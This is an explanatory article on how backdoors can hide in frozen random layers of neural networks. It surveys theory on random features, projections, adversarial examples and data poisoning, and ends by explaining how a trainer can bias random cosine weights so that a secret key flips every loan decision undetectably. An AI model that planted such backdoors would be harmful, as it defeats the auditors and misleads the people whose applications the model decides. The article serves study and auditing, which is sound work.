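# Hidden behaviour in fixed random and untrained parts of neural networks

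## Which parts of a neural network are never trained, and what could they hide?

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output. The output depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are arranged in layers. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks also contain numbers that training doesn't change, which are set by a random number generator at the start or chosen by a designer. A part of the network made up of such numbers is called an untrained component. A layer whose weights stay fixed while training changes other layers is called a frozen layer.

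Security researchers care about these parts because the designer specifies exactly which probability distribution each random weight should come from. Nobody can say in advance what a trained weight should be, since it depends on the data and on every step of the training run. An auditor can therefore test whether the random weights fit their specified distribution, but anyone who wants to tamper with them also knows exactly which distribution to imitate.

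### One input, followed through

The simplest case has two layers. A frozen random layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the random features, and a trained layer, the readout, turns those features into a prediction. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced a well-known version, random Fourier features. Each feature has the form cos(2π(⟨g,x⟩+b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers from the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and b is a random shift, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The term ⟨g,x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x. The readout multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total determines which of two answers it gives.

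As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a network has only three features and receives a loan application with an income of 0.5 and a loan amount of 1.0, each on a standardised scale. For the first feature, the generator supplied the weights 0.8 and −0.3 and the shift 0.1. So ⟨g,x⟩ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.1, the shift brings it to 0.2, and the feature's value is cos(2π × 0.2), or about 0.31. Suppose the other two features, which have their own random weights, come out at −1 and 1, and training set the readout weights to 2, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 2 × 0.31 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.52, which is positive, so the applicant gets the loan.

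Training chose the 2, the 0.5 and the 0.4. It never touched the 0.8, the −0.3 or the 0.1, and the decision depends on those just as much. If all three features changed sign together, the total would become −0.52 and the applicant would lose the loan, whatever readout weights training had found. (The planted cosine layers discussed later work by exactly this lever.)

### Where untrained parts occur today

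Recent theory still studies networks with a frozen first layer, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) do in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their first layer is a random projection, a Gaussian matrix that shrinks an input of n numbers to a shorter list of m numbers while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. The later layers train as usual. They argue that this is a natural way to save parameters, and they trained a small example on pictures of clothing. This makes the design plausible but doesn't show that many people use it.

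Reservoir computing, a method for predicting time series, is closer to industrial use. It uses a recurrent network, whose state at each moment feeds into its state at the next. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025), practitioners usually generate the input and recurrent matrices at random and keep them fixed. They train only the readout, in a single step. *Impact of Negative Weights on Performance in Reservoir Computing* (2026) fits it by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. *Reservoir computing based predictive reduced order model for steel grade intermixing* (2025) applies the method to industrial casting, where different grades of steel mix in the vessel that feeds the caster.

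Some adapters for large pretrained models contain frozen random matrices. An adapter is a small add-on that fits a model to a new task without changing the model's own weights. The standard kind, LoRA, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. VeRA instead uses one frozen pair of random matrices, shared across all the layers, and trains only two short vectors per layer. *PVeRA* (Fillioux, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probabilistic version, and *RandLoRA* (2025) uses random matrices for larger, full-rank updates. How the random matrices are saved matters for auditing. According to Hugging Face's documentation for a widely available implementation of VeRA, the saved file includes them by default, but a user may leave them out and rebuild them later from a seed, the short number from which a generator produces all the random values. The documentation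 does not guarantee that the rebuilt values will be the same on every device or in every future software version.

Random values are also used in compression. As a language model writes, it stores vectors for the text so far in a key-value cache, which grows with the text and takes up a lot of memory. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, rotate each vector at random before rounding it. After the rotation, every coordinate follows the same known distribution, close to a Gaussian in high dimensions, whatever the original vector was. One table of rounding levels, computed in advance, therefore works for all inputs, and the method needs no training data. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) notes that the rotation is fixed and the same for every vector. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), in *TurboQuant*, a Google Research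 post, report that the method cut the cache's memory use at least sixfold on one family of long-text tests. AMD has adapted the method for serving language models on its own chips.

In all of these cases, the model uses the random values every time it runs, but other random values are used only during training. The clearest example is BEST-RQ, a method for training speech models in which an encoder learns by guessing labels for masked stretches of audio. The labels come from a random matrix A and a random codebook (a list of reference vectors). The training procedure multiplies the audio features by A, rescales the result, and takes the index of the nearest codebook vector as the label. Training never changes A or the codebook. The Chinese company iFlytek used a variant on up to 13 million hours of audio, according to its *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). The codebook affects the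 finished encoder only through what the encoder learned from the labels.

Fixed random signs are also used in training very large language models. To save computing power, NVIDIA trains some models with four-bit numbers, where a single outlier can make the rounding of its neighbours less accurate. The recipe in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) spreads outliers out by flipping signs at random and then mixing the entries in blocks of 16. It does this only when computing how the weights should change, and it uses one random sign vector for all linear layers throughout the run. If that vector holds one sign per entry of a block, there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible vectors, so the choice of vector could hide very little. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports using random transforms of this type to help train a model of 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (word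 fragments).

Initial weights are a borderline case of untrained components, because networks normally start from random values that training then overwrites. In the usual set-up for LoRA adapters, which *How Low Can You Go* (2026) follows, one matrix starts random and the other at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it. Initial weights belong in the discussion because whoever supplies them chooses where training starts, and some trace of that choice might survive.

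### Planted, accidental or drawn out

People use "hidden behaviour" for several things that call for different evidence.

Someone may have planted hidden behaviour in a network's fixed random weights by choosing values that only look random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a trainer can do this while running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, tampering only with the random numbers. Their proofs cover certain networks with a single hidden layer and rest on cryptographic assumptions.

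Behaviour can also be present by chance, even when everybody drew the random values honestly. Consider a random unit that adds up 40 Gaussian weights, with a yes-or-no input switching each weight on or off. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about a trillion, and their totals all fall within an interval roughly 32 wide, so at least two totals must lie within about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of each other. When a model maps two clearly different inputs to almost the same output, the pair is called a collision. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that every honestly generated network of the type they study contains collisions that no efficient algorithm can find, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

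The choice of random values can matter even without an attacker. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) explains that some random codebooks in BEST-RQ spread the audio more evenly over their entries than others, and that more even use is associated with better pretraining. An organisation that draws only one codebook will not know whether it drew a good one.

Finally, later choices can produce behaviour from random values that contain nothing in particular. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example, an adapter called TinyLoRA that holds a set of fixed random matrices. Training sets only how much of each matrix goes into a mix, which then adjusts the main directions of the model's existing weight matrices. With 13 trained numbers, 26 bytes in all, reinforcement learning (training by reward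 for correct answers) raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on a test of mathematical word problems. Training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The random matrices gave training a few ways to adjust a model that could already solve most of the problems, and did not themselves contain any arithmetic ability. Morris and colleagues also raise the possibility that Qwen models saw similar examples in pretraining.

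An auditor who redrew the random values honestly and retrained the network would remove a planted secret, but would only replace one set of accidental collisions with another. In a case like TinyLoRA, the random matrices could pass every test because the information is in the 13 numbers trained afterwards.

### The bank and the trainer

Planted behaviour needs at least two parties, which Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate with a bank and a company it hires, "Snoogle". The bank wants a program that decides on loans from a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, but it lacks the expertise or the computers to train one. It does not trust Snoogle, but it can test the program by holding back some past applications and checking how often the program decides them correctly.

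That check is easy and catches a badly trained program, but it misses odd behaviour on inputs that almost never occur. Snoogle could build the program to approve any application after a tiny, secret change, perhaps to the last few digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this change to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service, and the bank would still see good accuracy figures.

The hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and the secret that lets someone use it is called the key. Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a key. The second takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ that is within a fixed small distance of x and to which the classifier gives the opposite label.

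The altered application x′ is an adversarial example, an input with a slight change that flips the model's answer. Ordinary classifiers have many of these even when nobody has tampered with the model, and anyone can search for them. A backdoor lets its holder produce them on demand, and it can exist even where the honest training method would have given a model with none. With the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, the key holder instead produces collisions, by making a large change to the input that hardly changes the output. In the bank's case, an application with very different contents would get nearly the same score.

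With black-box access, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. With white-box access, it has the complete description of the model, including every weight. Both terms describe the bank's access as auditor here, though much of the security literature uses them for the attacker's access.

### What "undetectable" means

Undetectability is defined by comparing two distributions of models, so it is not a property of any single model. One contains the models that honest training would produce (the reference distribution), and the other contains the models that the backdooring procedure produces. A backdoor is undetectable if an auditor who receives a model from one of the two cannot tell which one it came from. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for auditors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for auditors who see all the weights.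 The definition already covers the bank's accuracy check. If backdoored models were noticeably less accurate, an auditor could tell them apart by measuring accuracy, and the backdoor would be detectable.

"Cannot tell" has two meanings, and the stronger one uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time, the distance for a single toss is 0.1, the difference in their probabilities of heads. Someone who sees one toss from a coin that is equally likely to be either can guess which coin it was with at most 55% accuracy (a half plus half the distance). For 100 tosses, the event with the largest difference is "56 heads or more", which has a probability of about 0.82 for the biased coin and 0.14 for the fair one. The distance is then about 0.69, and the best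 possible guess is right about 84% of the time.

A white-box auditor sees every entry of a random layer at once, so a bias too slight to notice in one weight can be obvious across a million. The relevant distance is therefore between the distributions of whole models with and without the bias. If that distance is tiny, the distributions are statistically indistinguishable, and no test can reliably separate them, however long it runs.

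Computational indistinguishability is a weaker guarantee, requiring only that no efficient algorithm can tell the distributions apart with more than a tiny advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a size parameter n, and an advantage is tiny if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

Coin tosses show how two distributions can be far apart statistically but, as far as anyone knows, computationally indistinguishable. Suppose a cryptographic generator turns a 128-bit seed into 1,000 tosses. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences that real coins could give. The generator's output is always one of these, while real coins produce one with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷², so the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost exactly 1. But to check whether a sequence is one the generator can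 produce, a tester would have to search through the seeds, and nobody knows a practical shortcut for a good generator.

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues have this computational kind of protection, which lasts only as long as certain mathematical problems stay hard. Bogdanov and colleagues prove the statistical kind for their random projections, with the distance between the planted and honest distributions shrinking as the layer compresses its input more strongly. Even if the bank had unlimited time to try every candidate key and found one that works, it would learn almost nothing about Snoogle's honesty. Every planted layer has a working key, so if the two distributions are close, nearly every honest layer must have one too.

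## What does theory say about an honestly random layer?

An auditor needs to know how an honestly random layer behaves to judge one that somebody else supplied. Mathematicians can describe this behaviour precisely for cosine features and random projections. Large random layers behave very regularly when the inputs are chosen without looking at the weights, and much less regularly otherwise.

### Random cosines add up to a kernel

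A kernel is a function k(x,y) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method labels a new input by comparing it with the training examples and giving more weight to the similar ones. With N examples this usually takes a table of N² similarities, which is impractical for a large dataset. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the table with a frozen random layer. They chose the layer so that multiplying each feature of x by the matching feature of y and averaging the products gives approximately k(x,y).

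For random Fourier features the proof takes a few lines. Take two inputs x and y with difference δ = x − y, and multiply one feature's value at x by its value at y. The identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A−B) + cos(A+B) gives

2 cos(2π(⟨g,x⟩+b)) · cos(2π(⟨g,y⟩+b)) = cos(2π⟨g,δ⟩) + cos(2π(⟨g,x+y⟩+2b)).

The shift b cancels in the first term. The second term averages to zero because its cosine runs through two full cycles as b goes from 0 to 1. So twice the product averages to E cos(2π⟨g,δ⟩), where E is the average over random draws of g.

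The entries of g are independent standard Gaussians, so ⟨g,δ⟩ has the same distribution as ‖δ‖Z, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and Z is a single standard Gaussian number. Write φ(t) for E cos(tZ). Its derivative is −E[Z sin(tZ)], which integration by parts turns into −tφ(t). The only function with this property and φ(0) = 1 is exp(−t²/2). Setting t = 2π‖δ‖ gives

E cos(2π⟨g,δ⟩) = exp(−2π²‖δ‖²).

This is a Gaussian kernel. It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.82 at a distance of 0.1, 0.45 at 0.2, and less than 0.01 at 0.5. Rahimi and Recht's argument applies to the Gaussian and every other continuous kernel that depends only on x − y because, by Bochner's theorem, each is an average of cosines under some distribution of frequencies (after scaling).

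A real layer has a finite number m of features, so it gives an average of m random terms instead of the exact kernel. For any two inputs, each term has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the typical error is at most 1/√m. This bound is 0.1 with 100 features and 0.01 with 10,000. For inputs 0.2 apart, where the true value is 0.454, a layer with 100 features would typically give a value between 0.36 and 0.54, and a layer with 10,000 would give one between 0.445 and 0.463.

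Large errors are even rarer. Rahimi and Recht bound their probability for a variant that drops the random shift and uses both the cosine and the sine of each projection. For a fixed pair of inputs, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2), where m is now the number of cosine–sine pairs. With m = 100, the probability of an error of 0.3 or more is at most 2.2%. With m = 10,000, the same bound applies to errors of 0.03 or more.

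They also prove a stronger bound that covers all pairs of inputs in a bounded region at once, but it requires more features as the input dimension grows. For example, the bound requires about 100,000 pairs of features to guarantee, with 99% probability, an error below 0.1 throughout a ten-dimensional region of diameter 1.

Suppose a backdoor worked by adding a fixed vector s to any input, which reversed the sign of every feature and therefore every decision in the earlier loan example. Then ⟨g,s⟩ would have to be a whole number plus a half for every feature, and the average of cos(2π⟨g,s⟩) would be −1. The Gaussian kernel is never negative, so the stronger bound implies that an honest layer with enough features almost certainly has no such vector of moderate length. An auditor who found one would have very strong evidence of tampering, but finding one is hard because s could point in any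 direction in d-dimensional space.

In practice, the approximation works well on some tasks and badly on others. On the Adult dataset, a classification task with 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht got an error rate of 14.9% from 500 random Fourier features after 9 seconds of training, while an exact kernel machine got 15.1% after 7 minutes. On a forest cover dataset, 5,000 features gave an error rate of 11.6%, against 2.2% for the exact method. They explain that Fourier features suit tasks where a smooth interpolation between examples is enough, and do worse where the model has to memorise many individual examples.

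### Random projections preserve most distances

The corresponding result for random projections is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, state it as follows. Fix a finite set S of vectors with n entries each, and then draw an m × n matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If m is at least a constant times log|S|/ε², where |S| is the number of vectors in S, then with probability at least 2/3 every x in S satisfies

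(1−ε)√m‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖ ≤ (1+ε)√m‖x‖.

So after division by √m, the projection changes the length of each vector in S by at most a fraction ε. Applying the lemma to the differences between data points gives the same bound for the distances between them.

This holds because each entry of Ax is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation ‖x‖. The length of Ax combines m such entries, so it is rarely far from √m‖x‖. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the probability that a given vector violates the bound is at most about 2 exp(−50), or 4 × 10⁻²². A million photographs have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise differences, so the probability that any of them violates the bound is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An honestly random projection to 10,000 numbers will therefore almost certainly preserve every distance in the collection to within 10%.

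By the same calculation, the lemma covers only sets whose size grows at most exponentially with m. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images with 100,000 pixels. Multiplying a failure probability of 10⁻²² by that number gives a bound far above 1, so the calculation gives no guarantee for all of those images at once.

A simpler obstacle is that if m is smaller than n, some non-zero vectors satisfy Ax = 0 whatever the matrix is, and two inputs that differ by such a vector have identical projections. In the loan example, the first feature had weights 0.8 and −0.3, so raising the income by 0.3 and the loan amount by 0.8 leaves ⟨g,x⟩ unchanged. Anyone who knows A can compute such vectors with ordinary linear algebra. Keeping A secret is not a reliable defence, because an attacker with very limited access can reconstruct the matrix and then compute them, as shown in earlier work by Hardt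 and Woodruff that Bogdanov and colleagues cite.

The lemma holds when someone fixes the inputs before drawing the matrix, but fails when someone chooses the inputs after seeing it. It therefore applies to a company's existing records but not to an application that a customer has tailored to the model.

The lemma's probability also refers to an honest draw. "With probability at least 2/3" has no clear meaning for a single matrix supplied by a stranger, who may have picked it because it fails on one particular pair of inputs. An auditor can partly get around this problem by projecting the company's own records and comparing the distances before and after. This check is valid wherever the matrix came from, but it covers only those records.

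### Honest random networks have adversarial examples

Like ordinary trained classifiers, honest random networks have adversarial examples, and the reason is fairly simple.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(⟨wᵢ,x⟩),

where the sum runs over k hidden units. Each wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is a fixed activation function. Nobody trains any part of the network, and the sign of f(x) is its answer. The input x has d entries of ordinary size, which gives it a length of √d.

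Each ⟨wᵢ,x⟩ is then a standard Gaussian, so each hidden unit contributes a value of size around 1. Adding k such values with random signs gives a sum of size around √k, and dividing by √k brings the output back to a size around 1.

The gradient of f points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Here the gradient is a sum of k vectors of length about 1, again with random signs and divided by √k, so its length is also near 1. The second derivatives are of order 1/√d, so the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, and the network is almost linear within that range. If the output is 1, a step of length slightly above 1 against the gradient makes it negative.

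This step is tiny compared with the input. A 100 × 100 greyscale picture with a typical pixel value of 1 has d = 10,000 and a length of 100, so a step of length 1 changes it by 1%, or about 0.01 per pixel. For a large enough network, the exact theorem gives a step no longer than a constant times √log(1/γ) that flips the answer with probability at least 1 − γ.

For the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, Bubeck and colleagues point out that the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ would also work. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so adding or subtracting a single vector can flip the answers to most inputs. The vector looks much like a backdoor key, except that it isn't secret, because anyone with the weights can calculate it.

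The theorem builds on a result in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), which required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, while the images themselves, as vectors, had a length of 28. So at least in this small experiment, training didn't remove the weakness.

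*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the argument to any fixed number of layers. This is difficult because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient can change abruptly even over a short distance. They bound the total change in the gradient layer by layer and find that the narrowest layer up to a given point controls this change. As long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest, the network is nearly linear around a typical input, and a step of about 1/√d of the input's length flips the answer.

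The depth has to stay fixed as d grows. When the number of layers grows like a power of d, a random ReLU network can become nearly constant. It then gives almost every input the same answer, so it has no adversarial examples but is also useless.

These proofs also exclude extremely wide networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes that limit and allows almost any continuous activation whose slope grows no faster than a power of its input. While the earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, this one shows it only along the gradient. That is awkward to prove directly because the gradient depends on the random weights. But the slopes of the hidden units at x depend on the weights only through the numbers ⟨wᵢ,x⟩. Once those are known, the parts of the weight vectors at right angles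 to x are still independent Gaussians, so one can calculate how the output changes after a step along the gradient.

All of these theorems assume random weights in every layer, so they do not cover a frozen random layer with a trained readout. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu mention a result that trained two-layer ReLU networks are also fragile when the number of training examples is at most about √d.

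### How much can random layers resist?

However, Goldwasser and colleagues cite theory and experiments suggesting that learning with random features may have some inherent robustness to adversarial examples. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) provide both in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that, for a random network with infinitely wide hidden layers and an input x with n entries, the nearest input with a different answer is usually at least about ‖x‖/√n away, ignoring logarithmic factors.

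The guarantee is consistent with the attacks because it excludes only steps much smaller than ‖x‖/√n, and the attacks succeed with steps of about that size. Together, the two results show that random networks become fragile at about this scale.

The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. For a fully connected network with 10,000 inputs, the 95% guarantee rules out a change of answer only within a distance of about 0.0003, while the gradient attack needs a distance of about 1 to change the answer. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. In their experiments, the predicted scaling already fits well from about 100 inputs.

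A second part of their theorem guarantees more protection, but against a weaker opponent, who picks a direction without looking at the weights and moves the input that way. In the same network with 10,000 inputs, this opponent can move the input about 3 units with a 95% chance that the answer never changes along the way. With a million inputs the distance is about 30, while the gradient attack still needs only about 1. A random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so most of the movement has no effect on the output. Random layers therefore tolerate noise well but are vulnerable to an opponent who can read the weights.

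De Palma and colleagues also measured these distances in trained networks. On handwritten digits, the distances were close to those for random networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training reduced them by a factor of roughly three.

An auditor therefore cannot treat a small adversarial change as evidence of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that planted changes are smaller than natural ones, with a length of about d^ε for a small ε > 0 rather than about √d. But the √d comes from a general geometric argument about classifiers. With Euclidean distance and inputs of length √d, as in the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, a step of length about 1 is already enough to change an honest random network's answer. Whether a planted change is unusually small thus depends on how one scales the inputs and measures distance.

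### Every compressing projection has collisions

The vectors with Ax = 0 are easy to find because their entries can be any real numbers. Real data have limited precision. Pixel values, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 255. In their 2025 paper on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, Bogdanov and colleagues study the case where every entry of x must be a whole number between −B and B. They call this set of points a hypergrid.

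The factor κ, defined by ‖Ax‖ = κ√m‖x‖, measures how strongly A shrinks a grid vector x. An ordinary vector has κ near 1. The difference between two inputs with entries from 0 to B is also a grid vector. If κ is very small for that difference, the two inputs collide, meaning that they have almost the same projection.

A counting argument gives a rough estimate of the smallest achievable κ. The grid has (2B+1)ⁿ points. For each point x, the entries of Ax/‖x‖ are m standard Gaussian numbers, and the probability that all of them are small enough to give a factor κ is roughly κᵐ. The expected number of such points is therefore about (2B+1)ⁿκᵐ, so the smallest κ for which we expect at least one is about (2B+1)^(−n/m). For large B, this is roughly B^(−n/m), ignoring constants.

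Bogdanov and colleagues give two efficient algorithms for finding such points. One takes a random vector with Ax = 0, scales it to fit the grid and rounds its entries, so only the rounding error remains. The other reads the columns of A one at a time and chooses each entry of x to keep the running total short. Between them, the algorithms reach a κ of about (1/B)√(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

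These algorithms find vectors that shrink far less than the best ones that exist. For B = 1, n = 1,000 and m = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, an honest matrix should shrink some grid vector by a factor of 3⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00002. The algorithms find vectors that it shrinks by a factor of about 0.3.

Bogdanov and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that a better algorithm couldn't close the gap. First, they prove that no efficient algorithm gets far below 1/(B√n), about 0.03 in the example, if certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a short vector between two of its points. Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

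The other evidence concerns the range between 0.03 and 0.3. For most matrices, groups of very good solutions cannot all lie at certain intermediate angles to one another. Because of this gap, algorithms fail if their answer changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly. Bogdanov and colleagues use the gap to rule out a broad class of algorithms that read the matrix column by column, but a completely different method might still work in this range. Whether the lattice proof extends to this range is an open question.

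Users can even benefit from this hardness. Rounding the output of a random projection gives a short fingerprint of the input that roughly preserves distances. Some pairs of inputs badly violate this property, but nobody with limited computing power can find such a pair, even if they know the whole matrix. Planted collisions would undo that protection by giving one party a pair that nobody else could find.

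### Kernel theory and poisoned training data

Recent papers have applied kernel and linear theory to backdoors, but mostly to attacks that poison the training data. The attacker leaves the random weights alone, adds a pattern (the trigger) to some training examples and gives those examples false labels. The trained model then gives the false label to new inputs with the same trigger. These results show how easily a readout on honest features can learn a backdoor, but they do not cover tampering with the features themselves.

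*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyses kernel ridge regression, which fits a kernel model with a penalty λ on complexity. It assumes that the attacker places p poisoned examples, all with the same false label, near a point ζ. It also assumes that these examples dominate the prediction at the trigger. Their influence is then proportional to p/(nλ + k(ζ,ζ)p), where n is the total number of training examples. With nλ = 10 and k(ζ,ζ) = 1, ten poisoned examples have half the largest possible influence, and a hundred have 91% of it.

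The influence at another input x also contains the factor k(x,ζ). With the Gaussian kernel derived above, this factor falls to 45% at a distance of 0.2 from the poisoned cluster and to less than 1% at 0.5. Wide layers of random Fourier features approximate this kernel, so poisoning should affect them in much the same way.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, ask how strong a trigger has to be. They compare models with fixed features to models that learn their features, using a single neuron small enough to solve exactly:

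f(x) = ⟨w,x⟩ + (β/2)⟨u,x⟩² + c.

The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those examples the other label. If the neuron uses only its linear part, training tilts w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a new input shifts it by α in that direction, so the total effect is proportional to πα². To keep the same success rate, α must therefore grow like 1/√π as π shrinks.

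If the direction u lines up with the trigger, the squared term becomes a trigger detector. The weight β is proportional to πα², and the squared feature contributes another α², which makes the effect proportional to πα⁴. To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the linear case, but only about 3.2 times as strong when the model has learned the feature. In a test based on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is of order π².

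Frozen random features appear to be safer here. If u is random and never changes, its squared overlap with the trigger is on average only 1/d of the maximum, so the neuron hardly responds to the trigger. But this proof covers only a single neuron, and a layer of d(d+1)/2 random quadratic neurons can generally represent every quadratic function of its input, including the trigger detector. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, that takes 307,720 neurons, a large but possible number. Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for fixed features in experiments with larger networks, so it may hold at ordinary widths, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

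A stronger training trigger isn't always better for the attacker. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear models with about as many dimensions as examples. They vary the trigger's strength α in the training data but keep it fixed on new inputs. For squared loss, the model's response in the trigger direction is Aα/(B + Cα²), with positive constants A, B and C, so it rises to a peak and then falls as α increases. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to fit that they barely influence the rest of the model. ResNet-18, a larger image network, showed the same peak when 5% of its training examples were poisoned.

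This seems to conflict with Seddik and Seddik, who find that success levels off instead of falling. The results differ because Seddik and Seddik make the trigger on new inputs as strong as the one in training. Multiplying Flynn and colleagues' formula by another α gives Aα²/(B + Cα²), which also levels off. Flynn and colleagues also prove that, for squared loss, a trigger does the most damage when it points in the direction in which the data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply the same, although their text describes high-variance directions as easier to exploit.

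Earlier work designed attacks using the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks so wide that training hardly moves their weights, making them behave like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that one such attack succeeded every time on one task, but without a proved bound on its success. The paper's own attack works on linear models and ReLU networks with a single poisoned example, if the example is strong enough. Similarly, for fixed features, the square-root law of Seddik and Seddik implies that with one poisoned example among N, the trigger strength needed grows like √N.

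## Can a layer of random cosine features conceal a backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a layer of random Fourier features. The key is a moderately long vector that, when added to an input, reverses every feature and therefore the classifier's answer. A large layer with honestly sampled weights almost certainly has no such vector. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of layer, even given every weight.

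Snoogle, the company that the bank hired, uses the agreed data, draws the shifts b uniformly, and trains the readout by any method the bank likes, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. It cheats only by drawing the vectors g from the wrong distribution. It first draws a secret key s and then draws each g so that ⟨g,s⟩ falls very close to a half-integer, such as 7.5 or −2.5. Snoogle could even give the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program on the right data, because it tampers only with the random numbers that go into the program.

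### Half a cycle

The value of a feature cos(2π(⟨g,x⟩+b)) depends only on its phase, the fractional part of ⟨g,x⟩+b. If the phase is 0.13 for some input, the feature's value is cos(2π × 0.13) = 0.685. Adding the key s to the input adds ⟨g,s⟩ to ⟨g,x⟩+b. If ⟨g,s⟩ is 7.5, the cosine goes through seven full cycles, which change nothing, and then half a cycle, which reverses its sign and gives −0.685. If ⟨g,s⟩ is 7.52 instead, the phase becomes 0.65 and the value is −0.588, which has the right sign but is about 0.1 off.

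If ⟨g,s⟩ is a half-integer plus η, the new value is −cos(2π(⟨g,x⟩+b+η)). This differs from an exact sign reversal by at most 2π|η|, because the slope of cos(2πt) has magnitude at most 2π.

Reversing the sign of every feature reverses the answer whatever the readout weights are, as in the earlier loan example, where the total went from 0.52 to −0.52. Snoogle therefore doesn't need to tamper with the readout's training or know the weights in advance.

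If the features are reversed slightly inexactly, the total is too. Suppose all three values of ⟨g,s⟩ in the loan example are within 0.02 of a half-integer. Each feature is then off by at most 0.126. The readout weights were 2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the total is off by at most 2.9 × 0.126, or about 0.36. This puts it between −0.88 and −0.16, and the applicant still loses the loan. The key might fail for an applicant whose original total was only 0.2, because the error could be larger than that.

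The proof therefore has to assume a margin. Goldwasser and colleagues scale the vector of readout weights to length 1 and assume that the total for every valid input has an absolute value of at least m^(−a), where m is the number of features and a is a constant. If every ⟨g,s⟩ is within d^(−r) of a half-integer, where d is the number of input entries, the error in the total is at most 2π√m · d^(−r) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The key works on every valid input if this error is smaller than the margin.

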